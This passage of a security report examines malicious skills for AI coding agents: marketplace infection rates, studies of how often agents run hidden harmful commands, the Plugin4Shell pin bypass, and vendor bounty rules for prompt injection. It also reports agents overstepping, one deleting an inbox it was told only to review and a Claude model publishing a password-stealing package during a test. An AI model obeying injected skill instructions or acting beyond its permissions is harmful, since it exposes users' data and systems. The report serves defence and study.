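| Koi | 2,857 on ClawHub, early February 2026 | Malicious in Koi's audit | 341 | 11.9% |
| Snyk | 3,984 on ClawHub and skills.sh, 5 February 2026 | Malicious payload confirmed by a person | 76 | 1.9% |
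| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 on ClawHub | "Likely malicious" | 49 | 1.9% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 on ClawHub, 31 May 2026 | Automated verdict | 206 | 0.3% |

A single campaign, ClawHavoc, accounts for most of the gap between 0.16% and 11.9%. Without it, Koi would have found six malicious skills, or 0.2%. Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute 85 of their 157 skills to one actor, who copied a template and changed the brand name. The percentages depend on how many skills attackers uploaded, which is a poor guide to how many attackers there were or how many people they harmed.

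ClawHub was also a more attractive target than the two indexes. OpenClaw had suddenly become popular, and Snyk reports that a publisher needed only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account. Daily submissions across the marketplaces Snyk studied rose from under 50 in mid-January to more than 500 in early February. On 2 February, VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus programs, published *From Automation to Infection* (2026), which reported hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues had finished collecting data by then and did not include ClawHub.

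By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but their share had fallen to about 7.7% because ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The 0.3% figure from the end of May covers only skills that were still public after months of removals, so it doesn't show how many malicious skills had ever been listed.

The strictness of the test explains less than one might expect. Liu, Chen and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because they watched each run for only 60 seconds. In a sample of the candidates they had not confirmed, 1.9% were attacks they had missed. That rate would add about 80 skills and raise the share to 0.24%. But 93.2% of the sample contained code that the test had not triggered, so the purpose of that code is uncertain. Even if all 4,287 candidates were malicious, they would make up only 4.4% of the collection.

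Snyk's count of 76 is probably too low for a different reason. People reviewed only hundreds of the 3,984 skills, and some of the skills Koi found may already have disappeared. Snyk's automated check for suspicious downloads, which ClawHavoc depended on, flagged 10.9% of ClawHub skills. That is close to Koi's share, but some of the flags will be false alarms, so the similarity is only suggestive.

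Other sources give higher figures. In *SkillGate*, Yang and colleagues repeat a count of 1,184 malicious ClawHavoc packages, "roughly 20% of listed skills". Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites Bitdefender's estimate that 17% of the skills Bitdefender analysed in OpenClaw's first weeks carried malicious payloads. Both figures concern the same marketplace during the same wave of attacks.

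These shares don't measure the chance that a particular user has installed a malicious skill. Snyk says that a skill its readers installed in the past month has a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw, but that would be true only if people chose skills at random. Its detectors for critical problems flagged none of the hundred most popular skills on skills.sh. But one malicious skill can reach many people. Snyk (2026) describes a fake version of ClawHub's command-line tool that had 7,743 downloads when a researcher spotted it.

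### How often agents carry out harmful skills

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, tested whether two agents would follow a harmful skill. They took 471 Linux commands from a public library that security teams use to imitate real attacks. Six language models each wrote an innocent-sounding description of every command, which produced 2,826 skill files. Each file contained an instruction to run the command as a "mandatory preflight", a routine check before starting work.

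The researchers placed one file at a time in a project folder. They asked the agent to look through the files first, learn which skills were available, and then build a simple web app in the folder. So although the paper is about skills from public marketplaces, the agent encountered them in files it opened during the task.

Gemini CLI, running Gemini 3 Flash, complied with the skill in 95.5% to 96.1% of completed runs. Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source agent, running Qwen3-Coder-Plus, complied in 71.6% to 74.0%. Agents recognised the command as a threat and refused it in only 2% of all runs. Qwen Code complied less often with commands that sent data to another computer (38.5%, against 95.5% for Gemini CLI). It sometimes skipped a command only because it was unrelated to building a web app, so an agent that keeps to its task can apparently avoid some harm without noticing an attack.

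"Went along" usually means that the agent announced it would run the command. The researchers confirmed execution in only one of 5,629 runs. They blame their test set-up, which restricted what agents could change and stopped them after 120 seconds. That is plausible, but it means nobody knows how many attacks would have succeeded. The agents also had automatic approval for every action, so the study cannot show what a person or a second model would have blocked.

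The rate for Qwen Code was difficult to measure. Three small language models judged the transcripts, and individually they would have given rates of 22.4%, 72.3% and 94.8%. A researcher who read a sample without seeing their verdicts estimated 70.9%, which supports the majority vote. Yang and colleagues' rates count declared intentions and come from one task and one way of disguising the command, so it is hard to accept their claim that the rates are a lower bound on the risk.

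*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) separates plainly destructive instructions, such as an order to encrypt the user's documents and delete the originals, from other harmful ones. It tested models from 2025 in Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, with harmful lines hidden in 23 otherwise legitimate skills. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out 8.5% of the plainly destructive instructions in a single attempt, compared with 15.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, 18.3% for GPT-5.2, 46.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 68.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. The differences within one company's range are almost as large as those between companies, and the cheapest Claude model carried out the smallest share.

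Other lines were harmful only in some circumstances. A skill for making presentations might tell the agent to send a backup of each file to a central server. This is sensible in a company that runs such a server, but anywhere else it leaks the files. Without guidance, the models carried out between 41% and 79% of these instructions.

The researchers then added a company policy to the system prompt. Averaged over three models, the agents followed 46.8% of the instructions without a policy, and a policy warning against the instructions reduced this to 26.1%. When a policy expressly approved the instructions, the agents followed only 43.1%, so they failed to carry out more than half of the instructions they should have followed.

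For the circumstantial instructions, attackers who could also add a script succeeded 71.8% of the time, compared with 53.8% for text alone. Models often ran a script without reading it, and Cato's altered GIF Creator skill also relied on this.

The backup instruction shows why a compliance rate is not a count of vulnerable agents. If the company has forbidden such uploads, an agent that makes one has broken an explicit rule, although the rule was only text in a prompt. The agent's supplier may call this failure imperfect detection. If the company has no such rule, readers cannot tell from the transcript alone whether the agent did anything wrong.

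Both sets of results are also becoming dated, since newer models have replaced most of those tested. But the newest Claude models' resistance to ordinary prompt injection may not extend to skills.

### Removal and malware advisories

Registries for ordinary software packages have dealt with malicious uploads for years, and they don't record them as vulnerabilities. A registry such as npm, which distributes JavaScript code, removes the package and may leave an empty placeholder so that nobody can reuse the name. A malware advisory then identifies the package. GitHub's advisory database lists malware in a separate category. The Open Source Security Foundation maintains a shared collection of malicious packages, with identifiers that begin with MAL instead of CVE.

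Vulnerability notices and malware notices are separate because users need to respond to them differently. A vulnerability notice normally lists the version that contains the fix. A malicious package has no fixed version, so users have to delete it and assume that the attacker has every password and key the package could reach.

Skill registries have adopted the first half of this practice. Within 30 days, the operators of the two indexes removed 147 of the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues reported. When Unit 42 reported five more in the spring of 2026, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts behind them.

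Removing a malicious skill from a registry has limited effect on its own. ClawHub took down the fake command-line tool on 3 February, and later that day another Snyk researcher found it there again under a slightly different name. Removal also doesn't help people who have already installed the skill, who need a notice describing what to look for.

For now, such notices come mainly from security companies. Koi published the names of the skills it found and offers a tool that checks a user's skills against its database. Unit 42 lists names and file fingerprints. Neither company gives the skills identifiers from a shared malware database, so a user who wants to check a computer thoroughly has to consult several lists. OpenClaw handles flaws in its own program more systematically, with public advisories that other tools can read.

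There is enough material for a shared catalogue. *SkillScreen* (2026), a study of how to detect malicious skills, uses a collection grouped by structure into 4,575 families. The collection includes both marketplace skills and samples that researchers wrote for tests, so it is not a count of real attacks. Grouping skills by structure would suit an advisory database better than listing them by name, because attackers change the names within hours.

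### Who could have contained the harm

Calling a malicious skill "misuse" correctly blames its author, but a supplier can't conclude from that label that the platform did nothing wrong. Whether the platform was also at fault depends heavily on how the attack worked, as three of the skills in Koi's audit illustrate.

The ClawHavoc skills included instructions to install a program that was supposedly required before use. On a Mac, this meant copying a command from a web page and pasting it into the terminal. Users who did this ran the malware themselves, and the agent might not have been involved at all. Sandboxing the agent would not have helped, but ClawHub displayed the instructions and could have removed them.

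Another skill did search a betting market as it was supposed to, but one line among hundreds of lines of ordinary code gave the attacker control of the computer whenever the user ran a search. A careful reader could have found that line, but the agent's supplier was better placed to prevent the attack. If the agent had let the skill contact only the betting site, the search would still have worked and the skill could not have reached the attacker's server.

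A third skill posed as a weather tool, read the file in which OpenClaw kept its access keys, and sent the contents to an outside address. A weather tool has no use for that file. OpenClaw's policy treats an installed skill as trusted code, so under that policy the theft crossed no security boundary and was not the result of a vulnerability. The policy does not explain why a product that invites people to install strangers' skills stores its keys where any skill can read them.

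A marketplace's strongest defence is that nobody can read tens of thousands of skills by hand and automatic checks will always miss something. This is a fair defence when a trick is new, but a weaker one when the trick is already known. In May 2026, ClawHub's audit passed a skill that used nearly the same false prerequisite as ClawHavoc, more than three months after Koi had described it. Another skill got through with a file padded to 22 megabytes, larger than many scanners will read. If a scanner skips a file and the marketplace still displays "Pass", it assures users that the skill is safe without having checked all of it.

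Unit 42 also found skills that are hard to classify as malware. One offered comparisons of banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Each time it ran, it fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's site, so the publisher could change the recommendations at any time. It also told the agent to always use links that earned the publisher a commission. The skill stole no passwords, and many websites make money from similar links, though their readers can see whose site they are on. ClawHub could remove the skill for deceiving users without deciding whether to call it malware.

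In the other case, agents that had installed the skill pooled cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet. The operator bought a new token cheaply before distributing any, then put it on public sale, where outsiders could mistake the agents' activity for real demand. The people who installed the skill may have been victims, willing participants or a mix of both. A prompt before every payment would have let them refuse, but it would not have protected outside buyers from users who approved the payments.

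## Which supply-chain norms carry over

Programmers have long depended on strangers' code. A web application may use hundreds of libraries that its developers did not write, and a package manager such as npm downloads them from a public registry. Programmers and registries have developed norms for doing this more safely, such as checking who published a package and keeping to one reviewed version. Users also download and install skills written by strangers, so the same norms might protect them. How well each norm works for skills depends largely on whether it requires somebody to predict what the skill will do.

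### Install scripts, the closest precedent

An npm package can include an install script, which runs when somebody installs the package. Legitimate packages use these scripts for tasks such as compiling code for the user's computer. For sixteen years npm ran them automatically, with the user's permissions. As Durnas explains in *npm v12 delivers one of the biggest security improvements in years*, the scripts could come from any package in the dependency tree, which includes the libraries the chosen package needs, the libraries those need, and so on.

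npm's maintainers intended this, and people mostly did not treat it as a flaw in npm. When a script stole passwords, they blamed its author. The registry removed the package, advisories warned people who had installed it, and cautious developers could switch install scripts off. Anthropic's answer to Cato about skills follows much the same reasoning. Not everyone saw npm's behaviour this way, though. Code Mala Tang, in *npm v12 Disables Three Features by Default*, describes npm's recent change as finally addressing a ten-year-old CVE.

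That change followed a series of attacks through install scripts, including Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads between code repositories. stephane-robert.info lists when npm and its rival pnpm tightened their defaults.

| Date | Package manager | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | pnpm | Stops running dependencies' install scripts by default |
| February 2026 | npm | Offers a waiting period before it installs a new release, but leaves it off by default |
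| April 2026 | pnpm | Waits 24 hours by default before it installs a new release |
| 8 July 2026 | npm (version 12) | Stops running dependencies' install scripts by default |

Version 12 of npm also blocks dependencies directly from a git repository or a web address unless the user allows them. GitHub (2026), which owns npm, called all of these "security-related default changes". Like Microsoft with Office macros, it restricted a feature without describing the old behaviour as a vulnerability.

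Developers now approve install scripts package by package, and npm records their decisions in a project file that colleagues share. According to npm's documentation, npm silently skips the scripts of any dependency without an entry in that file. But an approved script can still download and run any code. Cato made the same complaint about Claude Code. npm's approval step therefore now only matches Claude Code's manual mode, which already asked before running the script.

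The new default is more relevant to load-time commands and the `allowed-tools` line, the two Claude Code options that let a skill's author avoid that question. An agent that followed npm's example would ignore both in an installed skill until the user approved them for that skill by name.

npm's example also gives Anthropic some support in the dispute about project files. The list of approved scripts is part of the project, so someone who downloads a hostile project also gets the approvals its author wrote. The project's own scripts still run as before. npm now protects developers from their dependencies, but it still assumes that they trust the project itself, which is close to what Anthropic assumes about a folder once the user has accepted the trust dialog.

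### Knowing the publisher

A registry can make a publisher's account harder to steal, although it cannot verify that the publisher is honest. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, has required two-factor authentication since January 2024. It also supports trusted publishing, in which an approved build service publishes the package, so the maintainer does not need to keep an access key that someone could steal. According to stephane-robert.info, trusted publishing works only with the large build platforms, which concentrates the risk in a few companies.

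These protections would work just as well for skills, because they protect the account rather than the content. Skill registries started with far fewer of them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, points out that anyone can publish a skill or impersonate a trusted brand. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a list of risks from a security non-profit, recommends that registries verify publishers' identities and protect brand names. Either measure would have made it harder to pass off a stranger's copy of Anthropic's GIF Creator as the original.

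Knowing who published a skill helps only while that publisher still controls it. *Plugin4Shell*, a report by AIR, which sells screening for agent add-ons, summarises earlier research in which the company took over the repositories behind 925 skills already in use. AIR puts the number of affected agents at 134,000. Users who had checked the original publisher would have had no reason to check again.

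### Review, and a skill whose instructions changed afterwards

SKILL.md is usually short and written in ordinary language, so even reviewers who cannot program can read it. OWASP notes, however, that an author can hide instructions in characters that a model receives but a screen does not display. Software can find such characters easily. But inspecting a skill will not reveal a harmful part that is outside it, a case AIR tested in June 2026.

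The stated purpose of AIR's skill was to design a web page for the user's brand with Google Stitch, a real design tool. The skill instructed the agent to first set up Stitch by following the online documentation. The address it gave belonged to AIR, not Google, so AIR could change the setup instructions at any time.

In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) checked the evidence available to an outsider. In September, the skill's file was still in a public plugin collection on GitHub, along with the proposal to add it and the review of that proposal. Hoppe found no malicious command in the file, which instructs the agent to treat the documentation as authoritative, install whatever is missing and avoid bothering the user with technicalities. Apart from the wrong address, an honest author might write the same guide for a new tool.

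The rest is AIR's own account, which Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*. AIR says it promoted the skill with an Instagram advertisement, that every scanner it tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, rated the skill safe, and that it then changed the linked page. The skill reached about 26,000 agents by AIR's count, some of them on corporate accounts. The new instructions were harmless and collected only the user's email address. The public file doesn't show how many agents followed them, and AIR had a commercial interest in reporting a large number.

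The mechanism does not depend on that number. A reviewer could have read every word of the skill and correctly approved it, since the harmful instructions did not yet exist. Those instructions reached the agent through both a skill the user had installed and a web page the user had only encountered. If the user considered who owned the page, they believed it was Google. A real attacker using this method would have written a malicious skill, as happened with the password-stealing invoice skill, and the attack would not have required a defect in the agent.

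Reviewers therefore have to check the addresses in a skill as well as its text. They can refuse any skill that takes instructions from a site its author doesn't plausibly represent, but they need some knowledge of where each company keeps its documentation. This rule would also exclude many useful skills. SiliconANGLE reports AIR's estimate that more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, draw instructions from outside sources that nobody has verified, though most of those sources may be legitimate.

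### Pinning

Developers pin a package by recording a hash of the reviewed version. If anyone changes even one character, the hash no longer matches and the package manager refuses the file. Pinning ensures that people run the version somebody reviewed, but it doesn't make that version safe. To cover a whole program, developers have to pin its dependencies too.

A skill's folder is easy to pin in the same way. However, the pin covers only what is in the folder, and AIR's test skill never changed. MCP servers raise the same problem. Red Hat (2026) points out that a plugin can pin a server's address, but the server's owner can still change its replies without changing the plugin or triggering any review. Skill authors could solve part of this by copying the documentation into the folder, though the copy may go out of date. They can't do this for a service whose purpose is to return fresh information.

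Pinning a skill to one version delays repairs, because the user doesn't get later fixes. OWASP asks users to pin skills by hash, verify a signature on each update and, in companies, have a person approve updates. That is reasonable for a company with security staff, but a person with twenty skills will probably either accept every update or install none.

#### Plugin4Shell: pins that agents did not verify

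In Plugin4Shell, which AIR published on 17 September 2026, the pin itself failed. Plugin marketplaces often distribute plugins through git, which identifies each saved state of a project (a commit) by a hash. A marketplace can review a plugin at one commit and pin it by recording that commit's hash in its catalogue. The agent is then supposed to install exactly that commit, whatever the plugin's author does later.

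AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested a plugin's pinned commit from git but did not check what they received. Git branches can be given chosen names and, unlike commits, can move to different code. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could name a branch so that git's lookup of the pinned commit returned the branch's code instead. The agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as a single line that compares the installed code with the pinned commit and stops if they differ.

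An attack could happen without any action by the user, because Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default (Sakis 2026, *Plugin4Shell*). An attacker could submit a harmless plugin, wait until people had installed it and the marketplace had pinned an ordinary update, and then switch the code, or could take over somebody else's plugin. Either way, the attacker would need control of the plugin's repository. Nobody had reported a real attack when AIR published.

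Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September.

| Agent | Fix | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June, but its release notes do not mention it. |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August | OpenAI listed the change in its release notes. |
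| GitHub Copilot | None reported | GitHub said that its platform blocks branch names of this kind. |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google confirmed on 4 August that it had deprecated the product and would not patch it. |

GitHub's answer is correct for plugins that GitHub hosts, and it protects Copilot users who install only those. But Sakis objects that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, where an attacker may be able to use such names. AIR adds that a marketplace could limit itself to GitHub, but that this would exclude hosts the agents officially support and would not stop the variant that affected Gemini CLI. Google's decision is harder on people who still use its agent, because the agent has a known flaw with no prospect of a fix.

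Plugin4Shell is a much clearer vulnerability than most of the disputed cases. GitHub's documentation describes a pinned plugin as immune to later branch changes, so an attack on Copilot breaks an explicit promise. For the other agents, the policy is implicit but strong, because a pin has no purpose except to fix the content. The user also did nothing careless. Yet Digital Matters found no CVE ID and no vendor advisory. Because of Anthropic's silence, a company that reads release notes to decide which updates are urgent had no sign that this one was.

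The two AIR cases need different remedies. An agent's supplier can fix a pin that does not work, but even a perfect pin would have accepted AIR's test skill, because the skill's content matched the pin.

### Signing and provenance

A digital signature lets a computer confirm that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that nobody has altered it since. Provenance is a record of where a package came from, such as the source code and build service that produced it. PyPI supports signed provenance records, which help when an attacker uploads a package that does not match its public source code.

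Signatures work on text as well as on programs, so a registry could require them for every skill. OWASP recommends that agents reject unsigned skills and that registries keep a public log of everything they publish, change or delete. An author could use the log to notice a release they had not made. A signature would also expose an altered copy of a well-known skill, if the agent knew the real author's key.

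Provenance adds less for a skill than for a compiled program, because a reader of SKILL.md already has the source and only needs to learn whose repository it came from. A signature doesn't show the signer's intent. AIR wrote its test skill and could have signed it properly. An attacker who takes over a repository may also get the signing key, depending on where the author keeps it.

### Scanning

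Scanners for ordinary packages look for known malware, suspicious code patterns and unexpected behaviour in a test run. They make mistakes, but a hostile program has to contain or download code that does the damage. A hostile skill can instead use plain-language instructions to get the model to do it. OWASP cites a test in which a pattern-matching scanner caught three of four malicious samples and missed the one that relied on natural language alone.

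Scanners also often flag harmless skills. In *AI Agent Skills*, Aguirre describes building a scanner for the security company Safety and running it on 238 of the most popular skills. It flagged 67, none of which turned out to be malicious. An early version had flagged about 30 skills on ClawHub because they sent an access key to the same outside address, which belonged to a legitimate service that connects skills to other companies' products. Another skill contained the phrase "Ignore previous instructions", but only in a warning to users about prompt injection.

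Aguirre says that a theft and a legitimate request can look almost identical, because both send a secret key to a web address and only the address differs. The legitimate invoice skill uploads a report to an accounting service, and a malicious copy could use the same command to upload it to a thief. To distinguish the two, a scanner would need to check the address against those that are legitimate for each skill, and Aguirre says a fixed rule would need an enormous list of them.

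A language model can judge context better than a fixed rule can. When Aguirre added a model to review the flagged skills, the false-alarm rate fell below 5%. That helped with safe skills that looked dangerous, but AIR's skill was dangerous and looked safe. A registry could catch careless attackers by scanning linked pages repeatedly, but a server can show a scanner one page and an agent another.

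### Least privilege

Under the norm of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions it needs for its task. Package managers are a poor model for this norm, because a library normally has all the permissions of the program that uses it, and npm's new default limits only what happens at installation. Phones are a better model, because an app has to request access to the camera or the user's contacts, and the operating system enforces the user's decision.

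OWASP wants skills to work more like phone apps. Each skill would declare the files, commands and web addresses it needs, and the agent would enforce that list while the skill runs. This would reduce the scanner's problem with destinations. If the honest invoice skill declares only the accounting service, an agent could block every other address without judging whether an upload is theft. AIR could have declared its own false address, but a user is more likely to notice a wrong address in a short list than in a long set of instructions.

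Such limits are practical for a skill's scripts, because a script runs as a separate program that the operating system can confine. They are much harder to apply to a skill's text, which stays in the model's context alongside the user's requests and any other skills. If the model sends an email an hour later, Claude Code cannot determine which skill's limits to apply.

A supplier could instead restrict the whole session once it contains a skill from an untrusted source, but this would also restrict the user's other work. OWASP's proposal for separate credentials is often more workable. If the agent has only a read-only database key while it uses a reporting skill, it cannot delete records, even if the skill's text leads the model to try.

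### Inventory and takedown

A company with an inventory of its software can find every computer that has a bad package. Companies could do the same for skills, and OWASP suggests recording each skill's version, hash and the date somebody last checked it. JFrog's *Stop Treating Coding Agent Plugins Like Settings* describes a commercial service that keeps approved plugins in one place and can show which machines downloaded a particular version.

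Such a service has records only of plugins that people obtained through it. A skill is just a folder of text, so a colleague can email it, or it can arrive inside a downloaded project. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that the same SKILL.md file also moves between registries. A hash will find exact copies, but changing one word changes the hash. An inventory would also have listed AIR's test skill without recording what its linked page contained on the day an agent read it.

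Registries can remove malicious skills as they remove malicious packages, but often too late. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. During a security test whose isolation had failed, a Claude model published a password-stealing package on PyPI. PyPI's defences removed it after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. A waiting period like pnpm's would probably have protected those systems. Skill registries could easily adopt one, though it would not help if a page that the skill links to changes after the wait.

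Deleting a skill may not remove its effects. OWASP warns that some malicious skills write instructions into the files an agent reads at the start of each session, such as its memory, and that those instructions remain after the user deletes the skill. According to Trent, relatives of the Shai-Hulud worm do something similar with Claude Code's settings. Ordinary malware can also leave programs behind, but a skill may leave a few sentences that look like the user's own notes. A useful takedown notice therefore has to list the other files to check.

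### What standards and registries have adopted

OWASP's list is the fullest attempt so far to apply these norms to skills. Many of its recommendations begin with "Require", but OWASP has no power to make registries or agent suppliers follow them. The June 2026 edition is version 0.5, and OWASP still classes the project as an incubator. OWASP's *API Documentation* describes an online service for using the list but notes that no version of the service is running.

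The sample files in OWASP's list can also mislead readers. One shows a skill with lines for a signature and permissions, but these have no effect unless the agent checks the signature and enforces the permissions. The open standard for skills does not require agents to enforce the permissions.

According to *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026), Agent Plugins 1.0 was published on 6 August 2026 by five companies that make or distribute agents: OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the maker of Cursor and the web company Vercel. It specifies how to package skills and MCP server configurations in a plugin that different agents can use. A shared format could make several norms easier to apply, since a registry could hash, sign and scan the same package for every agent. But an attacker could also use the format to package the password-stealing invoice skill, and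 one malicious plugin could then reach the users of several products.

Registries have made more progress with scanning. According to OWASP, ClawHub had no automated scanning when the ClawHavoc campaign began. It has since added it, and OpenClaw refuses to install quarantined releases. This protects users even if they do not read warnings, but only when the scanner recognises the attack. skills.sh shows visitors the results of Snyk's scans. For one skill, these include a high-risk warning about how it handles access keys and a medium-risk warning that it takes in outside content. The second warning would apply to many useful skills, so users still have to decide whether to trust the outside source.

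### Fixed code and interpreted instructions

All of these norms were made for code. A library's behaviour may be complicated and may depend on data from elsewhere, but a patient reviewer can in principle trace what its code does with each input. Most of a skill, by contrast, takes effect through a model that interprets the text, determines whether it applies to the user's request and selects which tools to use.

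A pinned skill can therefore behave differently when a user switches to a new model or loads another skill alongside it. Schmotz and colleagues' backup instruction, which told an agent to copy files to a central server, was sensible in one company but a data leak in another. Even a reviewer who understands every sentence can approve only the text, not everything a model might do because of it.

The model can also use whatever authority the user has given the agent. SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* examines marketplace skills that influence which libraries an agent installs. Such a skill does not have to contain harmful code, because the agent fetches that code with the library. npm's new default offers some protection, since the library's install script will not run without approval. But developers give that approval with an ordinary command, and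 an agent with shell access can run it too. A company that relies on npm's protection would have to make sure that a person, not the agent, approves the scripts.

This makes responsibility harder to assign. Tencent (2026) observes that the boundaries were relatively clear when human developers both made decisions and carried them out. If a skill recommends "a suitable library" and the model chooses a malicious one, the skill's author may have meant no harm, and the user may never have heard of the library. The library's author is plainly to blame, but nobody chose the library deliberately, as a developer does when adding a dependency by hand.

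A sceptic can reply that the contrast is exaggerated. A library running on a developer's computer can usually read the same files and contact the same servers as an agent. Many skills contain scripts, which are ordinary code, and Cato needed only a script to run its ransomware. Having a model interpret the instructions can even help, because it sometimes refuses harmful ones, whereas a processor carries out whatever a program contains.

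The sceptic is right about scripts, for which the old norms need little change, and partly right about authority, although an agent may already be signed in to email and company services that a library would have to break into. But skills are still less predictable than packages. Because the model interprets instructions, it can refuse a harmful one only if it recognises the harm, and it can misunderstand an honest one. Publisher checks, signatures and working pins are therefore as informative for a skill's folder as for a package, but review and scanning are less useful for predicting what will happen when an agent uses the skill.

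Limits on an agent's permissions apply however the model interprets its instructions. OWASP recounts how Summer Yue of Meta AI asked OpenClaw to review an email inbox without taking any action. The agent deleted large numbers of messages before it could be stopped, though no attacker or malicious skill was involved. With read-only access to the inbox, it could not have deleted anything.

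## What follows from the label

When a supplier accepts a report about its agent as a vulnerability, it usually repairs the product, warns its customers and pays the researcher. If it answers that the agent worked as designed, or that only the author of a malicious skill is to blame, users may see no change. Suppliers write their own rules for handling reports, but European law uses separate definitions, so a supplier cannot avoid a legal duty by choosing a different label.

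### What each label usually leads to

| | Vulnerability | Documented feature | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE ID | Usual for installed software, less so for hosted services | None | None |
| Repair | The supplier changes the product | None, or a clearer manual or prompt | The registry removes the skill, and the supplier may add safeguards |
| Warning to customers | Security advisory | The manual | Malware notice, if anyone publishes one |
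| Payment to the researcher | Bounty, if the supplier's rules cover the flaw | Usually none | Some suppliers pay |
| What a company's tools can find | Affected versions | Nothing | Names or fingerprints of known malicious files |

Many companies use scanners that compare the software on their computers with published lists of flaws. A CVE record names the product and often the affected versions, which the scanner can match against the installed software. Microsoft (2026) published a machine-readable advisory for CVE-2026-42895, a flaw in Copilot, even though customers did not need to take any action. Tenable's *Security Update for Microsoft 365 Copilot (July 2026)* (2026) lists a scanner check that was still in development at the end of July.

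A scanner that checks for vulnerable versions can't flag a documented feature, because the current version has it too. A company worried about skills that approve their own tools would have to search its employees' skill folders.

Suppliers often depart from this pattern. Anthropic fixed the plugin-pinning flaw without a CVE ID or a line in its release notes, and OpenAI fixed its Codex pipeline with no known CVE ID. OpenClaw, in contrast, published an advisory about a plugin function but changed only its documentation. A missing CVE ID is therefore weak evidence that the supplier did nothing.

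A CVE ID also doesn't show how urgent a flaw is. At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, Ray Carney of Tenable pointed out that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether an organisation should deal with it first.

### What four suppliers pay researchers to find

A supplier's bug bounty rules determine which reports earn a payment, but the supplier can still fix a flaw that it doesn't pay for.

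The 7 May 2026 version of Anthropic's bounty policy covers the company's infrastructure and code. In March, OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty to its security programme. The new bounty accepts reports of risks that do not meet the criteria for a vulnerability. Google opened a separate programme for AI products in October 2025 (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*). Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, covers the consumer version of Copilot and does not list GitHub Copilot.

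| Supplier | When prompt injection qualifies | Proof or condition | Where reports of jailbreaks or harmful text go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The policy does not name it | A working demonstration | A separate address for model safety |
| OpenAI | A stranger's text makes the agent do something harmful or leak private data | It must work at least half the time | Out of scope, apart from occasional private programmes |
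| Google | It causes a harmful action or data theft | The attack must cause a harm that the rules cover, such as changing a victim's account | A reporting function inside each product |
| Microsoft | It affects the security of someone other than the attacker | It must work on the latest version | The same portal, marked "AI derived harm" |

#### Effects count for more than technique

SecurityWeek reports that Google's AI bug bounty programme excludes prompt injection. But OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two prompt injections as examples of qualifying bugs. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. The two accounts are compatible if Google excludes only injections that change what the model writes. Google told researchers that a bounty programme is the wrong format for "content-related issues".

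In a November 2024 copy of its severity guide for AI systems, Microsoft rated an injection as critical if it could steal another user's data or act on their behalf without any click by the victim, and as important if the victim had to click something. Microsoft treated an injection that only influenced the model's output as a content issue and gave it no severity rating.

The payment also depends on the attack's effect. Microsoft offers up to $8,000 for "inference manipulation", its category for attacks on a model's responses, and up to $30,000 for code injection. If a report qualifies for both, Microsoft pays the higher amount. This gives researchers a financial reason to follow Thacker's advice and name the harmful action in the report.

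#### How reliable an attack must be

OpenAI's 50% threshold makes reports easier to check, since its staff can repeat the attack a few times and see whether it works. But the threshold is a poor measure of danger, because attackers can keep trying. An attack that works on 30% of independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five. It falls below the threshold, but could still be a vulnerability under the CVE rules.

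Anthropic sets no percentage but requires a working proof of concept. Its policy leaves researchers to guess whether a successful injection is a flaw in Anthropic's code or an issue of "model content and responses". In 2025 a researcher known as Wunderwuzzi used prompt injection to make Claude collect a user's private data and upload it to the researcher's own Anthropic account. According to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*, Anthropic itself first called this a model safety issue, then acknowledged that such reports were in scope.

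The policy is clearer about a mode in which Claude Code edits files without asking. If other software on the computer then runs the edited files, Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on, not a vulnerability. The wording makes no exception for edits caused by a hostile web page, although a user who lets Claude edit files has not agreed to let a third party direct those edits.

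#### Reports about other people's extensions

The rules offer little help to anyone who finds a flaw in a third-party skill or MCP server. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes systems that third parties own or control, and its bounty policy excludes "dependency hijacking", in which an attacker takes over a component a product relies on. OpenAI accepts tests involving MCP, but researchers must follow the terms of any third party whose service they test.

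Microsoft covers flaws in outside components that are part of the Copilot service, but not in content or applications that users create. Microsoft says its bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which ran for a month from February 2026 as part of a hacking event, also excluded badly designed agents that users had built.

These exclusions are reasonable for a malicious skill, but they should not prevent a report about the agent itself. The researcher would have to explain which part of the attack depends on the supplier's code.

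#### Reports of intended behaviour

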